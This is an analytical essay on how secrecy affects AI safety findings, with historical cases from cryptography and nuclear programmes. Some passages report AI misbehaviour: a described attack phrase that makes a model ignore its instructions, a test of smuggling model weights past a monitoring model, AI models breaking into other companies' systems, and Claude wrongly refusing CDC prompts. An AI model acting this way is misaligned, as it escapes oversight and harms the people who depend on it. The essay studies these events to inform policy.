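James Ellis wrote a history of GCHQ's work on public key cryptography in 1987, shortly after retiring. GCHQ decided to keep it internal, according to its own summary, which Gutmann quoted in *UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973* (1997). GCHQ released the history in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. A spokesman credited a government drive for openness, but Cocks said it was because he was about to speak at a public conference on cryptography, where people would ask whether the rumours about his earlier work were true. GCHQ did not publish Ellis's original 1970 papers until 2016, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis’s papers on public key cryptography*.

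Asecuritysite's *So who invented public key encryption?* (2019) records that the three British mathematicians received an engineering award in 2010. They entered the US National Security Agency's Hall of Honor in 2021, by which time the five outside researchers had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The Hall of Honor citation seems to have confused the mathematicians' work. NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* credits Ellis with the factoring method and Cocks with designing protocols afterwards, which contradicts Cocks's account and the dates of the GCHQ papers. Mistakes like this are harder to catch when colleagues know who did what but nobody can publish it.

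The outsiders may also deserve more credit than the dates suggest. Schneier on Security's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* points out that the British had not thought of digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. It also argues that the British did not see their discovery as a solution to key management, which is less convincing because Cocks says Ellis began with the cost of distributing keys.

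The three men went without public credit for more than two decades because their work was secret, but secrecy did not ruin their careers. Cocks became GCHQ's chief mathematician and said there was "some reassurance about being in the shadows". The case is unusual because outsiders rediscovered the work and made it famous. A secret result that nobody rediscovers may never bring its author outside recognition, and historians will have trouble finding it.

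### Patents under wartime secrecy

The best measurements come from patents. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studied the wartime secrecy orders that the US patent office issued from July 1940, the forerunners of today's invention secrecy orders. They had no expiry date and covered about 11,200 patent applications, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber. In November 1945 the office lifted nearly all of them at once, leaving fewer than 800 in force, most of them on nuclear energy.

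Gross combined archival lists of the orders with records of nearly 2.5 million patents granted between 1920 and 1979. He identified 8,475 of the secret applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He excluded the Manhattan Project's patents because most stayed secret after 1945.

Gross first compared companies' patenting before and after the war. A company whose wartime patent applications in a field were all under secrecy was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–1950 than a company with hardly any under secrecy, after allowing for its earlier record. The gap was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. Patenting fell most among small companies and those without government research contracts. He found no clear fall among companies with such contracts, which had a government customer and could ask to share secret work with suppliers.

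Gross then asked whether longer secrecy reduced later invention. He compared secret applications filed at different times before the mass release, since one from 1940 could stay secret for five years and one from early 1945 for only months. Comparing secret patents directly with others would have been misleading because officials had tended to pick important inventions. He therefore measured each secret patent's citations against those of other patents of the same age and type. Among companies without research contracts, the chance of a later citation, relative to the comparison patents, was about 13 percentage points higher for secret patents from 1945 than for those from 1940. The difference came mainly from citations by inventions filed three or four years later, which suggests that secrecy delayed some follow-up work but did not permanently prevent others from using the ideas.

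In the full sample, which included the contractors, Gross found that secrecy orders had no clear effect on whether a patent was cited. Patents carried no printed citations until 1947, so he could not use citations to count earlier follow-up inventions. As a check, he traced new technical words from patent titles and got similar results. He could not be certain whether the affected companies invented less or just patented less. The fields with the most secrecy orders kept growing quickly after the war, so the overall damage may have been small.

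The secrecy orders kept the technology secret. New words from the secret patents did not become much more common in other patents and in books until 1945. A government considering secrecy for AI would have to weigh that success against the delay to other people's work.

Gross measured companies and inventions, so his results don't directly measure effects on careers. A researcher in a classified AI programme may be more like the contractors, who kept a customer and some permitted readers, than like a small company that suddenly could not sell its invention. AI also differs because researchers often publish methods without patenting them.

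### Why researchers choose secret work

Researchers can share classified work with cleared colleagues. The National Security Agency has published an internal technical journal since the 1950s, and agencies hold conferences that only cleared people can attend. A mathematician can build a strong reputation among these colleagues without becoming known outside classified work. Publishing in such a journal cannot help much in getting a university job, but it lets specialists check and build on each other's work.

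Cocks told Chalkdust that GCHQ was more collaborative than universities. He said academics rarely stand up in a seminar with an idea they cannot make work, but GCHQ's staff shared unfinished ideas because they wanted a solution and did not much care whose it was. He also liked not being able to take his work home. Other researchers value serving their country, or want to use intercepts, satellite images and operational results that no university could offer.

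Government jobs have also had a reputation for being secure, although the cybersecurity agency with 250 hires in the queue was rebuilding after staff cuts in 2025. AI companies usually pay much more, so a researcher who could work for one would have to value job security highly to choose government.

Some arrangements reduce the harm to researchers' careers. Cocks found that he could not keep up with public research on his own, and as GCHQ's chief mathematician he helped set up the Heilbronn Institute for Mathematical Research in Bristol. Its academics spend half their time on problems chosen by GCHQ and the rest on their own research. This lets them keep publishing and gives GCHQ people who know the latest public results. Cocks naturally favours an institute he helped create, and his testimony does not show how its researchers' careers compare with others'.

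### Cleared staff at AI companies

AI companies now employ part of the classified workforce. OpenAI has cleared engineers who assist its Pentagon users, and it says that cleared safety researchers are also involved in the deployment. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have advertised jobs that require an active Top Secret clearance. Neither has published how many such employees it has, how long they stay or where they go next.

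Employers that require an active clearance avoid the long wait for a new one, but they can choose only from people who have recently worked for the government, the armed forces or a contractor. Many of these people may know more about the customer's needs than about how frontier models work. A company can instead sponsor one of its own researchers for a clearance, if that person is a citizen and the company can wait. These researchers can return to unclassified work at the same company, where managers already know them, so they probably put their careers at less risk than someone who joins an intelligence agency directly.

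### China's travel restrictions

China has begun to restrict travel by AI researchers at private companies, even those who hold no secret post. Some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to go abroad, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a May 2026 Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Previously, some AI engineers only had to report their travel plans. Officials choose people by their importance to the country, so the list could include a junior researcher but not a more senior manager. Some people have had to hand their passports to their employers, a practice that The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* traces to DeepSeek.

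By September, Beijing had extended the approval rule to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and nobody has published a list or count of those affected.

China's public travel rules are easier to confirm. Since 1 July, China has restricted companies from sending technical staff across borders as part of its controls on outbound investment (Australian Institute of International Affairs, *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*). Since 15 September, officials have also been able to stop anyone they judge a danger to the country's "industrial or technological security" from leaving (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

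An American with a clearance can resign and remain free to travel, but must still keep the work secret. A Chinese researcher on the private-sector list might not escape the restriction by changing employer, because the restriction is based on the researcher's skills. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious engineers might leave China earlier in their careers to avoid it. That is plausible, but no study has yet measured whether they are.

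## Safety findings that cannot be published

A safety finding is a result about a model's dangerous abilities, faults or misbehaviour that others would need in order to prevent harm. Publishing one can cause harm, and so can keeping it secret. The table gives three invented findings about a language model at an intelligence agency.

| Finding | Harm from publishing it | Harm from keeping it secret |
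|---|---|---|
| A question that gets the model to explain a step in building a weapon | Anyone can ask it | Little, once the developer has fixed the model |
| The model often drops the word "not" when it translates long reports from Farsi | Little | Other users rely on translations that say the opposite of the original |
| A phrase that, hidden in a document, makes the model ignore its instructions | Attackers can plant it in documents they expect the agency to read | Everyone else who uses the model stays open to the same attack |

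The US classification order does not require officials to estimate the harm that secrecy could cause. They may classify a safety finding if they expect its release to damage national security, even if withholding it is likely to do more harm. The order accepts that the public interest can outweigh secrecy in exceptional cases, but officials weigh this when they consider declassifying something, which may be years later.

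An official would probably classify the hidden phrase but could still tell the developer's cleared staff, who could fix that model. Companies that had built other models with the same weakness would not be told. Even the translation fault might be classified, because the word "Farsi" suggests which country the agency is watching.

### The nuclear classifier

People can sometimes act on a finding without seeing the secrets behind it. The best-documented attempt involves Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA staff know what someone trying to build a bomb would need to ask, but they cannot share that knowledge with an AI company's ordinary employees. Anthropic knows what people ask Claude but has to protect its users' data, so neither could give the other the material for building a filter.

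From April 2024, staff at the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) "red-teamed" Claude 3 Sonnet, meaning that they tried to make it misbehave by helping with nuclear weapons. They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, though it said it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations.

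After a year of this, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level the company's team could see. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations as a spam filter sorts email.

The two sides then had to check the classifier without using real conversations or nuclear secrets. Anthropic generated artificial prompts from NNSA's examples, more than 300 in all according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The company ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether each label was right. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

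Anthropic reported that in preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The 5.2% of weapons queries it missed made up 3.8% of all the prompts, so weapons queries must have been about 73% of the total (3.8 divided by 5.2). A test of 300 prompts would then have included only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 100 would have a 45% chance of flagging none of those 80.

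In real traffic, very few people who mention nuclear subjects are trying to build a bomb. Suppose 100,000 conversations mention them, and in 10 of those the user wants help with a weapon. The classifier would catch nine or ten of the 10, but with an error rate of 1% it would also flag about 1,000 harmless conversations.

The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of Claude's traffic. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing events. A second step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This result is useful but limited, because their prompts were deliberately alarming and a real offender would try to hide the purpose of the questions.

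AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* reports that Heidy Khlaaf, the institute scientist who objected to the companies' risk forecasts, considers the promise behind the project "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is pointless if Claude never saw any nuclear secrets. That goes a little too far, because the classifier can still identify someone looking for help that the model cannot give, and a capable model might work out some steps from public physics. The red team's findings would be the best evidence on how much Claude could reveal, but they remain undisclosed.

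Outsiders therefore have the scores but not the list of signs, the test prompts or the red team's results. They cannot tell whether the list covers the most important routes to a weapon, or how many real attempts the classifier misses. NNSA's checks make the scores more credible than a company's claim alone would be, though NNSA was also a partner in the project.

The arrangement also depended on good relations. In March 2026, after President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, NNSA ordered its teams to pause work that used the company's AI and sent Anthropic stop-work orders, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court did not say whether the safety testing was part of the work that stopped.

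### Tests by government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, tests models before and after their release. It works with security bodies to imagine how an attacker could cause serious harm, identifies the abilities a model would need to help, and builds tests for them. According to its *Our Research Agenda*, the institute has more than 80 automated tests for cyberattacks, the hardest of which need roughly an expert's skill. Automated tests often understate what a skilled attacker could get out of a model, so specialists in cybersecurity and AI also probe models by hand.

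The institute wrote questions asking for help with crimes, reworded them many times and had another model grade the answers. It has also built 50 tasks to test whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. In one related test, a system has to smuggle out a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without a second model detecting it.

The institute tells developers about dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and it briefs the British and American governments and their security partners. It tells the public less, saying its work is too sensitive to publish the full scope of its methods and aims. Its agenda describes the cyber and crime tests in some detail but leaves out its work on "dual-use science", meaning scientific abilities that are useful in research but open to misuse. Outsiders can therefore judge its cyber testing much better than its tests of whether a model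 could help someone make a biological weapon, for example.

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US government's AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test their models for national-security risks before release. That November, the institute and its British counterpart published a joint report on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, cyberattacks, software development and safeguards.

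Classified testing developed alongside this public work. In October 2024, President Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI in classified settings. The White House order of June 2026 then called for the secret cyber benchmark that identifies "covered frontier models". Putting a model in that category is itself a safety finding, since it means the model's cyber abilities have passed some threshold, but officials have no duty to publish it. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objects that outsiders do not know who will learn the test results. Even if the government announced that a model had passed the threshold, outsiders would not know how dangerous that made it.

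### The unpublished framework of August 2026

On 4 August the White House met Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and several smaller companies to go through a draft framework for the June order's voluntary reviews of models before release. The White House planned to share the details only with companies that might take part, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Nobody said publicly whether this was for national security or because officials did not want outside comment. The order classifies the cyber benchmark but does not require the rest of the process to be secret.

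At the August meeting, the White House did not let even the companies scan or photograph the text, although they had seen an earlier draft and sent back changes. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, from unnamed sources, that the companies were essentially working from memory. The sources said it was still unclear who would review the models and how the government would define a covered frontier model, a definition one of them summed up as "you know what I mean".

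The final version also had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by their unreleased models. The gap was conspicuous because in July OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic had then disclosed three similar break-ins by its own models. Companies can still announce incidents themselves, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. But Congress has passed no law on what counts as an AI incident or who should investigate it, whereas the EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

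Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision to hide the framework "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules". A commentator at Semafor also disliked the secrecy but doubted that it concealed much, because the government had hardly worked out how to evaluate the models. Axios's list of unanswered questions is consistent with that view. If that view is right, the secrecy hides the lack of a method and prevents outside researchers who could help develop one from seeing what is missing.

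The White House had still not published its framework for testing AI models as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### What a developer stops seeing on a classified network

Tests before release miss some faults, so developers also learn from how the model is used. On an ordinary commercial service, they can run automated monitoring, follow up complaints, examine some conversations under their privacy rules, and change the model or block a user. The litigation between Anthropic and the Pentagon produced an unusually detailed account of how much of this monitoring and control a developer can lose.

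| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Anthropic can review some of them | Anthropic cannot see them |
| Automated monitoring | Detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene | Records a risk score for prompts, which Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| Complaints | Users can send them to Anthropic | Anthropic depends on what the Pentagon or a contractor passes on |
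| Limits on use | Anthropic can block a user | Anthropic has only a contract |
| Fixing a fault | Anthropic can replace the model itself | Anthropic must supply a new model, which others test before it goes into use |

Each time Anthropic supplies a new model, cloud companies and the Pentagon test it on prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with earlier results and with human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, though it responds to the Pentagon's comments. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company told a federal appeals court it has no "kill switch" for the model once it is in use.

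Most of this comes from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. The company had good reason to emphasise its lack of access, because the government was claiming it could sabotage the model. But the government produced no evidence against his account and used his description of the testing in its own arguments. His account is probably accurate for Claude, though OpenAI keeps more access through its own filters and cleared engineers.

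The loss matters most for rare faults. Suppose a model makes a particular serious mistake once in every 10,000 prompts. A test of 1,000 prompts would miss it about 90% of the time. If officials then sent the model a million prompts a month, it would make the mistake about 100 times. The developer of a commercial service would have a good chance of noticing some of these. On a classified network, someone on the government's side would have to recognise the pattern and tell the developer. Anthropic discovered the nuclear classifier's false alarms by watching real traffic, which it cannot do with Claude Gov.

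### What Anthropic could learn about military use

The court records confirm much less about military use of Claude than journalists have claimed in reports on Iran and Venezuela. Emil Michael of the Pentagon wrote that Claude was part of the Pentagon's warfighting systems during active operations. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one of those operations, in a comment to a company that supplied software for it. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

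Nobody has said publicly what the executive asked. Judge Rita Lin asked about it at a hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* on 30 July, and the government's lawyer replied that the matter was not suitable for the public record because it concerned ongoing operations (Parloff, 2026). He did say that the executive had questioned whether it was right to use Claude there. Judge Lin later found that the record did not show whether the executive was worried about morality, the law or Claude's ability to do the task.

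A developer has good reason to ask whether its model can do what the military uses it for. In January 2026 Amodei had told Michael that the limits he wanted came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Somebody had to combine the military's knowledge of what it was using Claude for with Anthropic's greater knowledge of how Claude fails, and asking the supplier was one of the few ways Anthropic could start. The government's lawyer told Judge Lin that company executives had no business questioning how the military used the technology, and Michael had listed the question among his reasons for calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Judge Lin did not accept that the question showed any intent to sabotage, but another supplier could still reasonably conclude that it is safer not to ask.

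Anthropic's lawyer said at the hearing that the company had only second-hand information about how far agencies were winding down their use of its models. When Judge Lin asked whether any agency had expanded its use of Claude, the government's lawyer said he was not authorised to answer that day.

Feedback worked better outside the classified systems. In 2025, for example, Anthropic learned that the commercial version of Claude was refusing some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and worked with the agency on a fix. Yet Ramasamy also said that, apart from the dispute over usage limits, the company had "only ever received positive feedback" about Claude's performance from government customers. That may well reflect good performance, but a developer that cannot see how customers use its model cannot rule out that some had complaints that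 never reached it.

### What each remedy lets an outsider check

An organisation can use several methods to share part of a safety finding while protecting the rest. The methods differ in what an outsider must take on trust.

| Remedy | What an outsider can verify | What the outsider must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | If the tester releases the prompts and the tool, whether it gets the reported scores | That the prompts resemble the secret or private material |
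| Unclassified summary | Whether it fits other public evidence | That nothing left out would change its conclusion |
| Cleared outside reviewers | Who they are, who chose them and what they were allowed to examine, if the government discloses this | The reviewers' judgement, and that officials let them report their main concerns |
| Results without methods | Whether scores differ between models or change over time | That the test measures what its name suggests |

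Synthetic data offers the strongest check in principle, because other researchers can repeat the test. They could not do so for the nuclear project because Anthropic's announcement included neither the prompts nor the classifier. Publishing the harmless prompts would carry little risk and would let outsiders look for false alarms. The weapons prompts are harder to publish, because even synthetic ones could show which details NNSA worries about.

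A summary is easy to produce and can be enough for someone who only needs to know what to do. A warning such as "Do not rely on this model to translate negatives in long documents" would protect other users without mentioning Farsi or the agency. A summary is much less useful for judging a programme, because officials choose what to put in it.

Cleared reviewers can examine material the public cannot see, including prompts and complaints from a classified network. Of the four remedies, only cleared review could uncover a fault that nobody inside had noticed. But the reviewers sign the same secrecy agreements as everyone else, so officials can delete classified passages from their report. The report would be more informative if reviewers could say publicly that officials had removed something important, even without saying what it was.

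Publishing results without methods suits a test whose questions must stay secret, such as the cyber benchmark. Outsiders could partly check such a test by submitting models with known faults. Suppose they take 10 copies of a model, toss a coin for each to decide whether to plant a particular weakness in it, and ask the testers which copies have it. Testers who were only guessing would get all 10 right about once in 1,000 attempts. A good result would show that the test can find that weakness, though it might miss others.

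On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They later agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord asks companies to monitor their models during deployment as well as training, but Anthropic cannot monitor Claude Gov once it is deployed. An auditor would need clearances and the Pentagon's permission to examine how the department uses that model, and the companies can grant neither.

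## What earlier secret programmes show about safety

Classified AI programmes are too new to have declassified safety records, so the evidence on how secrecy affects safety comes from older technologies. Five cases are documented well enough to compare: a calculation about the atomic bomb, a Soviet reactor design, two American encryption systems and the US Navy's reactors. The questions in each case are whether secrecy hid a fault, whether insiders found it anyway, and what openness would have changed.

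### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

At a meeting of physicists in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to make its nitrogen nuclei react with each other. If each reaction released enough energy to start more, the burning would spread around the Earth. Hans Bethe, another physicist at the meeting, soon concluded that this could not happen. Oppenheimer still took the question to Arthur Compton, who then oversaw the research. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton's later remark that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

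At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski. In a 1991 interview quoted by Physics Forums user undefined314, Bethe said that Konopinski's work "put the question really at rest". The best-known account is a secret report that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946, a year after the first bomb test. It also covered the much larger hydrogen bombs that Teller wanted to build.

The three physicists compared how fast nuclear reactions would heat the air with how fast the hot air would lose energy as radiation. They called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. If it stays above 1 at every temperature, the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. For example, they assumed that any two nuclei that touched would react, and that all the energy would stay where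 it was released.

Even on these assumptions, the safety factor never fell below about 1.6, which it reached at roughly 100 billion degrees. Only a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres could heat enough air to that temperature, and another form of energy loss would then stop the reaction. The physicists still thought more work was "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental data.

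Secrecy did not hide an error in this case, and later public work supported the conclusion. After a 1975 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* revived the fear, Bethe explained in the same magazine why it was groundless. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, published a more general calculation in an open physics journal that also ruled out ignition.

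Openness would mainly have changed who took part in the decision. A few people who knew about the bomb judged a risk to everyone on Earth, though they could hardly have consulted the public in wartime without revealing it.

One correct answer is also weak evidence of how often such a group is right. In 1954 scientists from Los Alamos expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The ignition question left more room for error, because the physicists could exaggerate the danger and still get a reassuring answer.

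### Leningrad and Chernobyl

On 30 November 1975 an accident at Unit 1 of the Leningrad nuclear power plant damaged the reactor and released radioactivity. The reactor was an RBMK, the same Soviet design as the one that exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986.

The RBMK reactor had two dangerous features. Its cooling water absorbed neutrons, so when the water boiled into steam, the nuclear reaction could speed up and produce more steam. Its control rods, which operators lowered to slow the reaction, had graphite sections below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a rod was lowered from its highest position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core before the absorbing part arrived. This briefly raised the power there, so an emergency shutdown could begin by increasing the reactor's power.

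The fullest international account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It reprints the findings of a Soviet state commission, which concluded that specialists had understood much of the danger after the Leningrad accident. In 1976 a ministry commission called for a faster emergency shutdown system. But the official explanation for the accident was a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel, and nobody told the people in charge of other RBMK plants the real cause.

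The plants did receive a new rule about the reactivity margin, which is roughly the number of control rods' worth of absorption still in the core. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, operators needed the chief engineer's permission to keep the reactor running with a margin below 26 rods and had to shut it down below 15. Staff at Chernobyl and elsewhere thought the rule was for spreading power evenly through the core. They did not know that a low margin also made the reactor more likely to run out of control. Feynman had warned the Army at Oak Ridge about the same problem of giving people a safety rule without the reason.

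On the night of the Chernobyl accident, the operators ran the reactor below the 15-rod limit during a test. They probably did not know the exact margin, because the equipment that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure and became unreliable during the test.

Secrecy does not explain everything that went wrong. In 1983, staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered that inserting the control rods could raise the reactor's power. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants and promised to correct the rods but did not, and the plants never adopted the temporary limits he recommended. Many people apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. According to a passage reproduced on the blog page *The Soviet Union’s pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record*, the state hid information about reactor accidents even from the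 industry's managers and operators. That fits Leningrad but not the Ignalina warning, which reached the plants and had little effect.

The designers also knew of practical remedies. Less than a month and a half after the explosion, they announced measures that included raising the minimum margin from 15 rods to 30.

In August 1986 Soviet scientists told an international meeting in Vienna that the operators were mainly to blame, and they left out the fault in the control rods. Foreign analysts then tried to reproduce the power surge from the data they had been given. Some found that the known effects could not easily explain it and proposed that the rods had added to it. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. Working from incomplete data, outsiders had taken about a year to identify a fault that the Soviet industry had left in place since at least 1983, although they had the advantage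 of knowing that a reactor had exploded.

The IAEA advisers concluded that independent technical review would "surely" have revealed the design faults. That is probably right, but the Ignalina warning suggests that revealing them might not have been enough. The Soviet nuclear regulator was not independent and could not resist pressure for more electricity. Greater openness would probably have helped the operators better understand the danger, but someone with authority would still have had to order the repairs.

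### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let the government listen in when it had legal authority. Each chip had its own key, and two agencies would each hold part of it. When a call began, the chip sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained an encrypted copy of the key for that call. Investigators with authorisation could obtain both parts of the chip's key, use it to recover the call's key and decrypt the conversation. The National Security Agency had designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and kept it secret.

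Critics asked why anyone should trust a secret cipher from a spy agency. In response, the government invited 11 outside experts to examine it, provided they obtained security clearances, and five accepted. The president directed that the experts be shown the details of the algorithm, assess its capabilities and report publicly. The instruction did not cover the other parts of the system.

The experts (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) recognised that the cipher was only one component of the system and decided to examine the rest too. Some of it was still being designed, so *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* covered the cipher first and promised a final report on the whole system. They seem never to have published that final report.

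The panel met at a government research centre for three days in June and three in July. A full evaluation would have taken years of work, so they mainly reviewed how the agency had tested the Skipjack cipher. They also ran their own tests on the agency's computer, with help from its staff. They found no shortcut for breaking the cipher.

They also estimated how long Skipjack would resist an attacker who tried every key. Its keys had 80 bits, compared with 56 in the Data Encryption Standard, the main public cipher of the time, so it had 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times as many possible keys. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would be 24 halvings, or 36 years, before searching Skipjack's keys cost as little as searching the older cipher's keys did in 1993.

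The panel's verdict on the cipher has held up. The agency published Skipjack in June 1998. In their first week of analysis, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues broke a version with three of its 320 XOR operations (a simple way of combining bits) removed, as they reported in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts* (1998). They did not break Skipjack itself, but their result suggested that it had a smaller margin of safety than the panel's report had implied.

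Matt Blaze found a flaw elsewhere in the system. He worked at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of AT&T, which sold a phone device containing the chip. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the National Security Agency gave him samples of Tessera, a computer card with the same escrow system, and agreed to let him publish his findings. He could not study the secret cipher, so he examined how the card made users send a valid access field.

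The field had 128 bits, of which 32 identified the chip, 80 held the locked key for the call and 16 formed a checksum. The receiving chip did not have the sender's key, so it could not tell whether the locked key was genuine. It checked that the field was valid using only the checksum, a number with just 65,536 possible values.

A user could therefore try random fields on their own chip until one passed, which would take about 65,536 attempts on average, or about 44 minutes at 25 attempts a second. The receiving chip would accept the false field and decrypt the message normally, but an investigator could not recover the key from it.

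The government's defenders said the flaw did not make users' calls less secure. *A history of backdoors* (2015) quotes Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, as saying that Blaze had not questioned the protection the chip offered. The US standards agency, NIST (1994), said that the "basic design objective" had been met. Baker was right about honest users, but the government had also promised access for investigators, and anyone willing to run the search could block that access. Criminals could do so more easily by encrypting their messages with other software first.

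It is unclear whether the agency already knew about the weakness. Its staff had briefed the cleared panel on the structure of the access field in June 1993, ten months before Blaze wrote his paper, but the panel had postponed its judgement on that part. The weakness went unreported partly because secrecy limited who could look for it, and partly because the panel had little time and narrow instructions. Frankel and Yung later described further attacks on the system in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*.

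Openness from the start might have exposed the problem before manufacture, though it would not necessarily have saved the policy. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists other explanations for the end of key escrow, including legal challenges, opposition in Congress and companies' fear of losing foreign customers.

Blaze also depended on his employer. Some AT&T executives could not understand why he wanted to publish, but managers at Bell Laboratories supported him.

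### The Data Encryption Standard

Secrecy about the design of the Data Encryption Standard hid a strength of the cipher. IBM designed the cipher around 1974, and the US government adopted it in 1977. The cipher was public, but IBM and the National Security Agency withheld the reasons for parts of its design. Critics were particularly suspicious of its S-boxes, the tables that scramble small groups of bits, because the agency had been involved and might have hidden a weakness in them.

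In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a general method of attack called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the encrypted versions differ. Some patterns appear more often than they would by chance, and these reveal information about the key. The S-boxes turned out to resist this attack far better than random tables would have.

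The IBM team designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) to resist differential cryptanalysis. Biham and Shamir report in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, revealed shortly before their book went to press that his team had known of the attack in 1974. Coppersmith writes in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that, because of the team's safeguards, an attacker needs more than 10¹⁵ bytes (about a million gigabytes) of chosen text, all encrypted with the same key.

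The National Security Agency had asked IBM to keep the technique secret, according to the encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard*. Like GCHQ's discovery of public-key cryptography, the technique stayed secret until outsiders found it independently. Coppersmith explained that it worked against many ciphers and that publishing it could have harmed national security.

Users of the standard were safer because insiders knew about the attack, but designers of other ciphers did not know they had to defend against it. FEAL, a Japanese cipher from the 1980s, proved highly vulnerable, and Biham and Shamir developed the first version of their attack while studying it. Publishing the attack in the 1970s would have helped designers protect new ciphers, but would also have shown attackers how to break existing ones.

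The same agency weakened another part of the standard. It pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two settled on 56. This made the number of possible keys 256 times smaller than with 64 bits. The key length was public, and Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman warned in 1977 that it was too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine that found a key in less than three days.

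The secret head start also had limits. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui, a researcher at Mitsubishi Electric, published a different attack, linear cryptanalysis, which needed less data than Biham and Shamir's. The designers had protected the cipher well against Biham and Shamir's attack, which they already knew about, but had not optimised the S-boxes to resist Matsui's.

### US naval reactors

The US Navy has used nuclear reactors at sea since 1955 and keeps most details of their design secret. It says its ships have operated for thousands of reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) without a reactor accident. That is the strongest safety record of any large secret programme in this comparison, although the Navy is the main source for it.

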